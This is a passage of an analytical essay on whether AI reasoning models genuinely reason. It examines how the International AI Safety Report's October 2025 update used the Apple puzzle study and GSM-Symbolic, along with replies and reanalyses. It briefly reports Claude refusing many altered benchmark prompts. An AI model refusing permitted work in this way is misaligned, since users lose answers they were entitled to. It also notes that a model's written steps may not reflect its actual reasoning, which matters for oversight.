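| Sceptical | Cai and colleagues | 35* | Poor spatial reasoning |
| Sceptical | Boye and Moell; Asperti and colleagues | 36; 37 | Correct answers through flawed logic |
| Improvement | Castelvecchi | 8 | Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad |
| Improvement | Humanity's Last Exam | 13* | Rise from under 5% to about 26% |
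| Improvement | DeepSeek; Google; Yan and colleagues | 23*; 30*; 31 | Higher scores on science and mathematics tests |
| Improvement | Xu and colleagues; Yang and colleagues | 22; 32 | Benefits of mathematical reasoning in other fields |

Three works on each side carry the asterisk, but DeepSeek and Google reported scores for their own models, while Apple tested models that other companies had built.

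Bengio and colleagues cite no study as evidence that the models generalise. Their claim about other fields is the nearest they come to doing so, since skill that carries over from mathematics to software would be a form of generalisation. But they support that claim with a survey and a position paper, not an experiment. The position paper is listed twice, as references 32 and 42. None of the update's 168 references is a reply to the sceptical studies.

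The October update therefore makes the debate look more one-sided than it was. A rise in scores is evidence of generalisation only if the problems were new to the models. The Olympiad sets new problems each year, and Bengio and colleagues describe the questions in Humanity's Last Exam as novel, but they draw no conclusion about generalisation from either. The update also omits the January edition's paragraph on success without memorised answers and its statement that memorisation and reasoning can exist in the same model, although the evidence for both had grown.

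### The footnote on "reasoning" and "think"

In the update's highlights, Bengio and colleagues put "reasoning" and "think" in quotation marks and explain in a footnote that the words refer to "observable changes" in how models process information. They write that they do not mean to imply that models are conscious or have human-like cognition. The change they mean is the longer chain of thought. They leave it to scientists and philosophers to debate whether this is reasoning "in a deeper sense".

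The footnote lets the writers use the ordinary name for these models without taking sides. By its definition, a model that produces its steps by matching patterns is still "reasoning". The footnote's deeper question therefore differs from the one in the debate paragraph. The sceptical studies in that paragraph concern how models perform on harder or reworded problems, which researchers can test. The update uses the phrase "genuine reasoning" for both questions.

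Bengio and colleagues are not always as cautious as they are in the footnote. The chapter's key points describe techniques that teach AI systems "to reason step-by-step", with no quotation marks around "reason" in the original. In the section on monitoring, they write that a model's stated steps do not always represent its "true reasoning", which assumes that the model does reason.

### What would count as reasoning

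In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue that imitating the way people think through a problem can itself be a form of reasoning, even without understanding. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity. A reasoning model writes a step, uses it to work out the next one, and can correct some of its mistakes along the way. It therefore gains information from its own output, unlike a parrot repeating words. People also learn to reason partly by imitation, and often use shortcuts whose principles they have not fully grasped.

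Kempt and Lavie accept that this kind of reasoning is brittle, because the models lack common sense and experience of the physical world, and one wrong step can spoil everything after it. Their definition is a more serious problem, because it would include a pocket calculator, which also solves problems. They can exclude calculators by requiring "intellectual capacity", but then they have to show that a language model has one, which sceptics deny. They also cite an experiment by Pfau and colleagues (2024) in which meaningless filler could replace the written steps without changing the result. In such cases the useful computation happens outside the visible text, so the model cannot be solving the problem by imitating a person's written reasoning.

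In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) argues that "reasoning" is the wrong word for what language models do. Standard definitions describe reasoning as logical and systematic thinking. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) based on the text so far. Developers train it to match the patterns in its training text, but this does not force it to obey rules of logic. When its output is logical, Højer attributes this to regularities in the data.

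Højer makes logical consistency precise with two conditions. The first is that rewriting a text without changing its logic should shift the model's predictions by no more than a small amount, ε. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 90% and a wrong one 10%, and changing the names in the question shifts these to 70% and 30%. The distance between the two sets of predictions is 0.2, so ε is at least 0.2. The second is that if a continuation y follows from a text x by a rule of logic, the probability the model gives to y after x, written κ(y | x), should be at least 1 − δ, where δ is also small. For a perfectly consistent model, both ε and δ would be zero.

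Experiments that reword questions measure something close to ε, so these conditions link the philosophical question to test results. But Højer argues that even a good result would show only that the model's predictions were stable. Because nothing in the model's training guarantees logical consistency, Højer would call its process "inference", in the statistical sense of predicting from data.

This sets a very high standard for reasoning. People's judgements also change with the wording of a question, as the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed, and nothing guarantees that people will be logical. If people reason despite this, a small enough ε and δ might be enough for a model too. Describing a system by its probabilities also doesn't rule out logic, since one could describe a proof-checking computer this way, with every probability equal to zero or one.

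In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) propose a different test, based on what can change a thought. Someone who was sick after eating a certain fish may feel nauseated by its smell, even after learning that the cause was poison. Repeated harmless exposure can weaken this association but argument cannot, whereas an inference responds to reasons. The philosophers compare further training to exposure and reward, and conclude that if language models think at all, they probably do so only by association.

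The obvious objection is that a model can change its answer when a user corrects it in conversation. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that the model has not gained a new belief, because its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, stay the same. Their conclusion therefore depends on beliefs existing only in the weights. If the text of a conversation can also hold a belief, a model that changes its answer when given a good reason looks much more like a reasoner.

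In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) would not take high scores as proof that a model reasons either. They suggest that a model that outperforms people may have seen many similar problems, and that a small change in format may still make it fail. Researchers can test the second claim by changing the format. The first can explain away almost any success unless someone checks the training data for similar problems. Floridi and colleagues also argue that models do not reason because they only continue text according to learned probabilities, an argument that no test score could refute.

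Kempt and Lavie agree with these critics that 2025 models were brittle. If the brittleness disappeared, they and Højer could still disagree about the word "reasoning", but most of the practical worry in the debate paragraph would be gone.

### What reaches the summaries

The update barely mentions the debate in the parts that busy readers are most likely to see. In the highlights, the debate appears only in the footnote, while the main text refers to "reliability challenges" and to a gap between benchmark results and real-world effectiveness. The chapter's key points describe improvements in mathematical and logical reasoning on standard tests as "particularly significant", with the caveat that these tests are narrower than real-world problems. Neither summary mentions pattern-matching, rephrased questions or contamination.

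Both summaries therefore convey the evaluation gap but don't mention that some researchers doubt whether the models worked out their exam answers. The official press release, PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), also omits the debate, but it adds that the best score on a set of real software engineering problems rose from over 60% to over 70% after the writers had finished the update.

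On the day the update was published, the Chair, Bengio, and the two lead writers, Clare and Prunkl, described its findings in an opinion article, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They call reasoning models a major advance and infer that AI capabilities are more likely to keep improving than to level off. This is more confident than the update, which leaves open whether new techniques will fix the models' flaws. But the update carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the Chair or any individual writer, so the article is not a guide to the series' official position.

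The article does not mention the debate over reasoning either, but it contains two related cautions: developers sometimes optimise models for benchmarks in ways that "don't generalize smoothly to real applications", and progress has been greatest where answers are easy to verify. Reinforcement learning would produce this second pattern if it mainly improved the kinds of work it can reward, and the gains would then be narrower than the word "reasoning" implies. But progress is also easiest to measure in those fields, so improvement elsewhere may be harder to detect.

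## The puzzle experiments cited for pattern-matching

Bengio and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may rely on pattern-matching, and their main evidence is *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025. Shojaee and colleagues wanted to know why reasoning models score higher than ordinary ones. Reasoning models might have seen more of the benchmark questions, used more computing power when answering, or learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The researchers could not separate these explanations using published mathematics tests, so they used puzzles whose size they could control.

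### What the mathematics scores suggested

The researchers first compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. A reasoning model writes far more per attempt, so they gave both models in each pair the same total number of tokens. The ordinary model could then make more attempts, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. On MATH-500, a selection of problems from MATH, the two kinds of model did about equally well. The reasoning models were ahead on the 2024 AIME exam and further ahead on the 2025 exam.

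All the models scored lower on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, while human contestants scored higher. If the newer exam was easier, the models' lower scores suggest that questions from the older one had leaked into their training data. Bengio and colleagues also cite the study in their passage on contamination. The comparison is only suggestive, because each exam has 30 questions and those that people find easier are not necessarily easier for a model.

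If leaks explain the drop, the reasoning models had their largest lead on the test with the fewest leaked questions. A lead that came from contamination would probably be smallest on that test. Leaked questions may instead have helped the ordinary models catch up on the older tests. The October update does not mention this possibility, which favours the reasoning models.

### The four puzzles

In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row must swap sides by sliding or jumping into a single empty space. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks in as few moves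 as possible.

Shojaee and colleagues made each puzzle harder by adding disks, checkers, people or blocks, while keeping the rules the same. Solutions lengthen at different rates across the puzzles. Checker Jumping with *n* checkers of each colour takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, so four of each colour take 24, while River Crossing with three pairs takes 11. The researchers tested the two matched pairs of models and several other reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini. They generally made 25 attempts at each size and allowed Claude and DeepSeek up to 64,000 tokens. A program checked every move and marked the whole answer wrong if any move was illegal.

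On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on moderately hard puzzles. On the hardest, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, although the reasoning models could handle somewhat harder puzzles before this happened. The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles got harder, until they neared the puzzle size at which their accuracy collapsed. They then began to write less, even though they had plenty of tokens left. This drop was clearest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude.

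The researchers also extracted every complete solution that Claude 3.7 Sonnet considered in its chain of thought and checked whether it worked. On towers of one to three disks, Claude often found the right solution early and then tried wrong ones. With four to seven disks, its proposed solutions became slightly more accurate as it continued. With eight or more, they were almost all wrong throughout. The October update's phrase "early fixation on wrong answers" therefore describes only the failed attempts.

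In another test, the researchers gave the models a procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt. Following a procedure should be easier than devising one, but the models did no better and still failed at about the same puzzle size. A revised version of the paper reports the same result for Checker Jumping. But that procedure was a search that tries each possible move and backs out of dead ends, so the models still had to find the solution. Only the Hanoi test separates following a method from finding one, and the models probably already knew that method because it is famous.

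### The arithmetic of the Tower of Hanoi

To move *n* disks, one moves the *n* − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, then the largest disk to its destination, and then the smaller disks on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. One, two, three and four disks take 1, 3, 7 and 15 moves, and *n* disks take 2ⁿ − 1. Ten disks need 1,023 moves and 15 need 32,767, but choosing the next move never gets harder for someone who knows the rule.

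*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Anthropic's model Claude Opus largely wrote, estimates that writing a move takes ten tokens. The table uses this figure and also gives the chance of completing the shortest solution without a mistake, assuming that a model's errors are independent and that it never corrects them.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the move list | Success at 99% accuracy per move | Success at 99.9% | Success at 99.99% |
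|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Almost zero | 2% | 66% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Almost zero | 0.03% | 44% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Almost zero | Almost zero | 4% |

A model limited to 64,000 tokens could write out the solution for 12 disks but not for 13, and the solution for 15 would take more than five times that limit. Even a small error rate can cause a collapse well before that. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve most eight-disk towers but hardly any 12-disk ones.

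### From collapse to pattern-matching

The inference Bengio and colleagues draw from the collapse requires that the puzzles were solvable and that the models had enough room to write out the solutions. It also requires that the models failed because they lacked a general method, not because they made mistakes in applying one. Finally, it assumes that a model without a general method must have solved the easier puzzles by matching patterns.

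Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat in every puzzle with more than three pairs, but such a boat cannot get six or more pairs across. As Lawsen pointed out, models scored zero on these puzzles even if they recognised that the task was impossible.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test using only solvable cases. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four people. A boat that size allows a simple routine in which two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and that pair crosses again with the next. The routine takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs, so Gemini's success showed that it could repeat a pattern accurately for a long time, but not that it could plan well. It had the most trouble with four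 or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work.

In their revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with six or more pairs. They pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs, which take only 11 crossings. The finding still holds for the models they tested, but other reasoning models may not share the weakness. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with a two-person boat, which Shojaee and colleagues had used for three pairs.

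The original study included towers of 15 disks, whose solutions could not fit within the 64,000-token output limit. Lawsen also cites an informal replication in which a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop to avoid a long answer. Shojaee and colleagues dropped towers of more than 12 disks from the revised version.

These limits cannot explain where the collapse began. The reasoning models started to fail at seven or eight disks, where the answer needs at most about 2,550 tokens. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50. Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed well below the limit and suggests that they misjudged how much they could write. That might explain an unfinished answer, but not an illegal move early in the list.

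Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each request starting where the last had ended. Gemini still failed consistently at around eight disks, which supported this part of the Apple finding. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and began to struggle at four disks. They often moved disks back and forth legally without getting closer to a solution.

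The October update's statement that the models had "adequate computational resources" is therefore fair for the sizes at which their accuracy first collapsed. At eight disks, the allowance was about 25 times what the move list required. The statement is wrong for towers of 13 or more disks, and no amount of computing power could have solved the impossible river crossings. Even 12 disks could be too many, because the prompt asked for the complete list of moves in both the reasoning and the answer, which would take about 82,000 tokens. Policymakers might also assume that "computational resources" included the ability to run programs, which the models did not have.

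Whether the models lacked a general method is harder to settle. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, to write a program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. So the models could express a method that works for any number of disks. Standard programs for the puzzle are widely available, so the models may have memorised the method. Shojaee and colleagues give this as a reason for not allowing tools. But a model that has memorised a general method still has one, so its failure to list the moves must have another cause.

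That cause could be small errors in carrying out the method. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first mistake on a ten-disk tower typically came at around move 100, long before the models reached their output limit. A model that gets 1% of its moves wrong would also make its first mistake at around move 100 on average, whatever the length of the solution. But other results do not fit a fixed error rate. The first mistake came sooner with eight disks than with ten, and models sometimes failed earlier with 12 disks than with ten.

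The Apple researchers also checked whether randomness in how a model picks each token caused the failures. When they removed this randomness from DeepSeek-R1, the model collapsed at eight disks, where it had solved 18.2% of the puzzles with the randomness. This rules out unlucky token choices as the main cause, but not errors in the calculations the model makes before choosing a token.

### A model of accumulating errors

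Raju and Netrapalli (2026) argue in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* that such errors explain the collapse. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on the first *c* moves of a ten-disk tower. They numbered the disks at random, so that a memorised list of moves would not fit, and gave the models a rule for choosing which disk to move. The rule is to write the move's number in binary and count from the right to the last 1, which gives the disk's place in order of size, starting from the smallest. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, with the last 1 third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves.

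The models' accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, although the rule left them almost nothing to work out. Raju and Netrapalli attribute this to attention, the mechanism by which a model decides how much weight to give each part of the earlier text. They propose that small inaccuracies in attention add up over a long text until the model produces a wrong token. From this idea they derive a formula for accuracy, *a*:

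*a* = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2)

Here *r* is the level of noise, *q* is roughly the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong, and γ and Γ are the incomplete and ordinary gamma functions. If *q* is 2, the formula simplifies to *a* = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)). With *r* at 0.0001, accuracy is 98% for 50 moves, 63% for 100, 22% for 200 and 6% for 400. If errors were independent and accuracy were the same 63% at 100 moves, it would be about 80% at 50 moves and 40% at 200. Under Raju and Netrapalli's formula, accuracy therefore stays near-perfect for longer and then falls more steeply, which looks more like a collapse of reasoning.

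The formula matched most of their results on eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts, whereas the formula that assumes errors are independent fitted poorly. The first formula failed for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but worked once they made the model follow a fixed procedure. Gemini may have been switching between methods for numbers of different lengths.

A good fit does not prove that attention is the cause, and Netrapalli works at Google DeepMind, which built two of the three models. But the experiment shows that models can collapse even after successfully following a correct rule. Shojaee and colleagues could fairly reply that carrying out steps reliably is part of reasoning. The experiment does not refute their finding that models are bad at long, exact procedures, but that finding does not imply that the models succeed by pattern-matching.

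### Uneven performance across puzzles

The Apple study's best evidence for pattern-matching is the contrast between puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, with near-perfect accuracy, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing examples with more than two pairs are scarce on the web, so the models may not have memorised them. This suggestion is the closest the study comes to the interpretation in the October update.

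Lawsen's other explanation is that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. A simple rule determines each move in the Tower of Hanoi, while a shorter planning puzzle can require harder decisions. Shojaee and colleagues reply that there are far fewer possible 11-move river crossings to search than 255-move Hanoi solutions. This does not answer Lawsen's objection, because a solver who knows the Hanoi rule does not need to search. Neither side examined the training data, so it is still a guess that memorisation explains the results.

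### Newer models

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) reports results for six models on nine kinds of puzzle, including the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing and Checker Jumping. Accuracy again fell steeply as the puzzles got harder, but the stronger models reached higher levels before failing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the Apple researchers had also tested, usually failed by the third level on the more demanding puzzles. GPT-5 Pro often reached the fifth or sixth level and solved about 80% of all its puzzles, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview solved over 70%.

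Utsho and colleagues conclude that the models rely on brittle rules of thumb. They assume that a model's performance would decline gradually if it truly reasoned but collapse abruptly if it matched patterns. But elsewhere in the paper they note that the formula for independent errors predicts a sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi, so an abrupt collapse cannot distinguish reasoning from pattern-matching.

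The models' uneven performance across puzzles is better evidence for the paper's conclusion. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve the hardest Rubik's Cube level but failed early on several other puzzles. GPT-5 Pro did best overall but failed at the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, which Gemini and DeepSeek passed. Reliance on familiar patterns is only one possible reason for this unevenness, though, since the puzzles also differ in how much planning and tracking of positions they require.

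Results on block-stacking are more favourable to the models. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro still performed well when researchers disguised the problems by rewriting them as graphs. Its reasoning grew longer in proportion to the number of logical steps, as expected if it worked through them one by one. The researchers interpret this as genuine reasoning. The disguise makes it less likely that the model was reciting familiar puzzles, though it could still have learned a general technique from similar problems.

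*LEAD* (2026) uses a more informative design for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. The researchers give the model the best strategy, allow no external tools, and ask for each move and the resulting position. They can then tell whether the model chose the wrong move or chose correctly but lost track of the position. They also compare solving the puzzle in one long text with handling each move separately, given only the current position. A model that succeeds on separate moves but fails in the long text can apply the strategy but has trouble keeping track of where it is in the puzzle.

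The newest models in these experiments are about a year older than the leading models of December 2026, so the results do not show where today's models would collapse. The number of disks is also a misleading measure of progress. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a model has to halve its error rate per move to solve the taller tower as reliably. Going from eight disks to 12 would require cutting that rate to about one-sixteenth.

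## Reworded questions, spatial tests and flawed solutions

The October 2025 update supports its suggestion that models are pattern-matching with a second Apple study, which used school mathematics instead of puzzles. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) started from GSM8K, a public collection of more than 8,000 word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The best models in the study answered about 95% of the GSM8K test questions correctly. GSM8K was so popular that some questions had probably leaked into training data, and the researchers wanted to know whether the scores would hold up on new versions of the questions.

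### Templates and longer questions

The researchers picked 100 test questions at random and turned each into a template, replacing names and numbers with blanks. They set a range for each blank and added conditions to ensure, for example, that a total divided evenly. They filled in every template 50 times to make 5,000 questions, or 50 exams of 100 questions each. They then tested 25 models, with eight solved examples in each prompt. Most were small models that anyone can download, but four came from OpenAI, including the early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview.

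Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the 100 originals. Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 87% to 79.1% and o1-preview from 96% to 92.7%. GPT-4o hardly changed, and o1-mini rose from 93% to 94.5%. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. A model that had memorised the exact wording should have done worse with new names too, so memorised wording was probably not the main reason for the lower scores.

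Mirzadeh and colleagues also made some questions longer. In one original question, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $6 + $25 = $31. In a longer version, the rate drops again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, so the call costs $6 + $7.50 + $10.50 = $24. The longest version also includes a 25% discount on any bill above $10, which lowers the total to $18.

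Gemma's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 68.1% with one extra condition and to 41.8% with two. The researchers thought this accelerating decline was consistent with pattern-matching. But the longer questions are also harder, so a fall in accuracy is compatible with every explanation of the original scores. The result for o1-preview is more informative, because the extra conditions did not lower its accuracy. It scored 92.7%, 95.4% and 94.0% on the three versions. The October update does not mention this result.

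### The irrelevant statement

In another variant, the researchers added a statement that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are slightly undersized. The undersized kiwis still count, so the total the problem asks for is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B subtracted the five undersized kiwis and answered 185.

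The table shows the percentage of questions that five of the models answered correctly.

| Model | Full GSM8K test | The 100 originals | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 83.7 | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.3 | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.2 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 95.1 | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
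| o1-preview | 94.9 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

These are large losses on primary-school mathematics, but they don't look like memorisation. A model that had memorised the original kiwi problem would tend to ignore the new statement and give the old solution. The models instead tried to use the statement. School problems rarely contain a number that the solver doesn't need, so "use every number" works on most of them, which makes it a shortcut by the definitions in the first section.

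Another experiment makes simple pattern-matching a less convincing explanation, because some models failed even when matching the pattern in front of them would have given the right answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues showed models eight solved versions of the same problem, with different numbers and no irrelevant statement, before asking the question, so a model only had to copy the steps. Some models improved a great deal, but others, including ones that did better on the ordinary questions, hardly improved.

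### Where the 65% comes from

In the October update, Bengio and colleagues write that reasoning models' performance can drop "by as much as 65% when benchmark questions are rephrased". But the figure comes from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model that is not a reasoning model, and from questions that had an irrelevant statement added rather than being rephrased. Its accuracy fell from 83.7% on the full GSM8K test to 18.0% on those questions. The "65%" is also ambiguous, because the model lost 65.7 percentage points, which is 78% of its original score.

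The two reasoning models lost much less. On the questions with an irrelevant statement, o1-preview's score fell by 17.5 points and o1-mini's by 29.1. When the researchers changed only names and numbers, which is closer to rephrasing, o1-preview scored 3.3 points lower than on the 100 originals and o1-mini scored 1.5 points higher. The study therefore provides almost no evidence that rephrasing hurts reasoning models, although it shows that irrelevant information could mislead early reasoning models.

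The mistake probably began with the study's abstract, which reports drops of "up to 65%" across "all state-of-the-art models" without naming the model whose score fell most. Later researchers have described the test correctly. For example, *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) attributes the 65% to a single added clause.

The February 2026 edition of the report also describes the test correctly. Bengio and colleagues write that accuracy on mathematics problems can fall significantly when someone inserts irrelevant information, and they cite the same study. They no longer give a figure, mention rephrasing or single out reasoning models. They use the result as an example of unreliability instead of evidence for pattern-matching, which is a safer reading. But they do not mention the error, so someone who had read only the October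 update would have no reason to doubt the 65%. The new sentence is also in the present tense, although the models tested date from 2024.

### Were the smaller drops real?

The losses from new names and numbers are small enough that chance might explain many of them. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a post by Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, reanalysed the published scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues had found it striking that a model's score varied between sets of 100 questions. But if a model gets each question right with probability *p*, its number of correct answers will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)). For Gemma 2 9B, with *p* at 0.791, that is about 4.1. The actual standard deviation was 3.0, so Gemma's scores varied less than this formula predicts, probably because all the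 sets used the same templates.

Ivanova and colleagues then tested whether each model did worse on the new versions than on the originals. For 21 of the 25 models, the difference was not statistically significant. Three did significantly worse and one, Llama 3 8B, did significantly better. Across all the models, there was weak evidence of a decline.

Even these few significant results may be unreliable. In the original table of scores, Llama 3 8B has the same average and spread on the new questions as the version that Meta trained further to follow instructions, although the two differ by 20 points on the full GSM8K test. The two versions of Gemma 7B, one of the three models that did worse, also have identical results. For each pair, the table may list one version's scores twice by mistake.

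Ivanova and colleagues also argue that the new questions were harder because they contained larger numbers. In the study's own example of a template, a child has 62 toys in the original question, but the new versions allow only totals between 100 and 500. The team estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the sums in this template right 86.6% of the time with numbers close to the originals and 82.1% of the time with the larger ones. This 4.5-point difference is almost as big as the model's 5.9-point drop across all the templates. For Llama 3 8B, however, the larger numbers made a difference of less than one point.

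In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that the critics misunderstand reasoning. Someone who understands a problem should solve it whatever the characters are called, so there should be almost no variation to explain statistically. They accept that the drops are not statistically significant on the critics' assumptions. They also checked the calculations that Gemma 2 9B wrote out, and found 98.9% correct on the original questions and 98.3% on the new ones. If a question takes four calculations, the difference would lower the score by only about two points, but Gemma lost almost eight, so arithmetic probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

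Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) later made the most thorough check, in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. They reran 20 of the open models and recorded the result on every question, which let them account for some templates being harder than others. They found a significant change in eight of the 20 models, and confirmed that the new questions tended to contain larger numbers. After they adjusted for the size of the numbers, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight.

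Długosz and colleagues also changed the format of the solved examples to try to find out why those eight models had done worse. Phi-2 no longer did worse when it wrote a short program to do the calculations, which suggests that its problem was arithmetic. The smallest Gemma model recovered when it first listed the quantities in the question, so it may have been mixing up what each number referred to. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the team found no better explanation than patterns learned from the training data, though they could not rule out sensitivity to the format.

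A non-significant result does not prove that a model is unaffected, because with only 100 original questions, a real drop of a few points can easily go undetected. The evidence still supports a much weaker conclusion than the one in *GSM-Symbolic*: a few small models may have relied on familiar patterns, while others were bad at arithmetic or lost track of quantities. Adding irrelevant statements significantly lowered the scores of all 25 models in Ivanova and colleagues' analysis, and none of these objections applies to that result.

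### Perturbation tests on newer models

It is less clear that the models were wrong to use the added statements. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a report on the forum LessWrong, describes a new version of the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant statements, so the experimenters had Claude Opus 4.6 write new ones and ended up with 945 usable questions. On the full set, scores fell by almost as much as in the original study.

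The experimenters then used another model, GPT-5.5, to check whether each statement was irrelevant, and only 117 of the 945 passed. One rejected statement said that officials had reviewed three of a basketball player's baskets and confirmed them as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could well change the total. One accepted statement offered a discount on orders of 50 or more, but the customer was buying fewer. On the 117 questions with accepted statements, the models' scores fell by between zero and two points, and none of the drops was statistically significant.

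This suggests that many of the errors came from reasonable readings of unclear questions. The GPT-4o result is especially strong evidence, because the same model lost 32 points in the original study. But the filter may have made the test too easy. If GPT-5.5 can identify a statement as irrelevant, other models probably can too, so the filter may have removed fair questions that would have misled models along with the unfair ones. When the experimenters used Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, its judgements differed from GPT-5.5's on many borderline cases, although the losses remained close to zero.

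Ambiguity also doesn't explain every mistake in the Apple study. In one question, Liam buys $291 of school supplies at today's prices, with an added note that prices were 10% lower last year. The reasoning model o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90, although the question was what Liam should pay now. To settle how common such errors were, someone would need to review Apple's own questions and have people answer them too.

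*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tests eight models on harder mathematics, using problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions with their text changed in 13 ways. The leading commercial models mostly handled the changes, except that Claude refused to answer many of the altered prompts. A refusal earns no marks, but it is weak evidence that a model could not have solved the problem. Open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average and up to 100% under some changes.

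The commercial models' results are good evidence that these models don't depend on the exact text of a problem. The results are weaker evidence against contamination, because both exams were public and a model might recognise a problem from its training data even in altered text. The open models' failures are also hard to interpret. The researchers attribute some of them to the way a model splits unusual text into tokens, which can prevent it from reading a problem it could otherwise solve.

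In the same study, the researchers also gave models several unrelated, unaltered questions to solve one after another in a single prompt. Open-weight models of many sizes became less accurate on the later questions, and the researchers suspect that the working for earlier ones interferes with attention. A model that had memorised the answers should have recalled them in any position, so these results suggest that the models have trouble with long texts.

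Other changes preserve a problem's logic more cleanly than adding a statement does. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* describes a 2024 study in which Chen and colleagues changed only the order of independent facts in a question, and accuracy on deductive problems fell by more than 30%. This suggests that models had learned to expect facts in the order they would need them. But this study also predates most reasoning models.

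The language of a question can affect scores as much as its wording. MGSM-Pro, a benchmark described by Mila, the Quebec AI institute, applies the template method in nine languages. In many languages with little text online, models' scores fell sharply when the numbers changed. The mathematics is the same in every language, so a model that reliably solves a problem in English has not necessarily learned a method it can use in the others.

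### Spatial tests

The update's example of poor spatial reasoning comes from a study by Cai and colleagues, since renamed *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025). They compared GPT-5 with its predecessor o3 on pictures that require judging positions, sizes and hidden parts. GPT-5 was reliable on basic photographs and generally good at describing objects' relative positions. It was no better than o3 at inferring objects' true relative sizes, which requires allowing for their distance from the camera. In one puzzle, it recognised all the visible blocks but did not infer that others must be hidden behind them.

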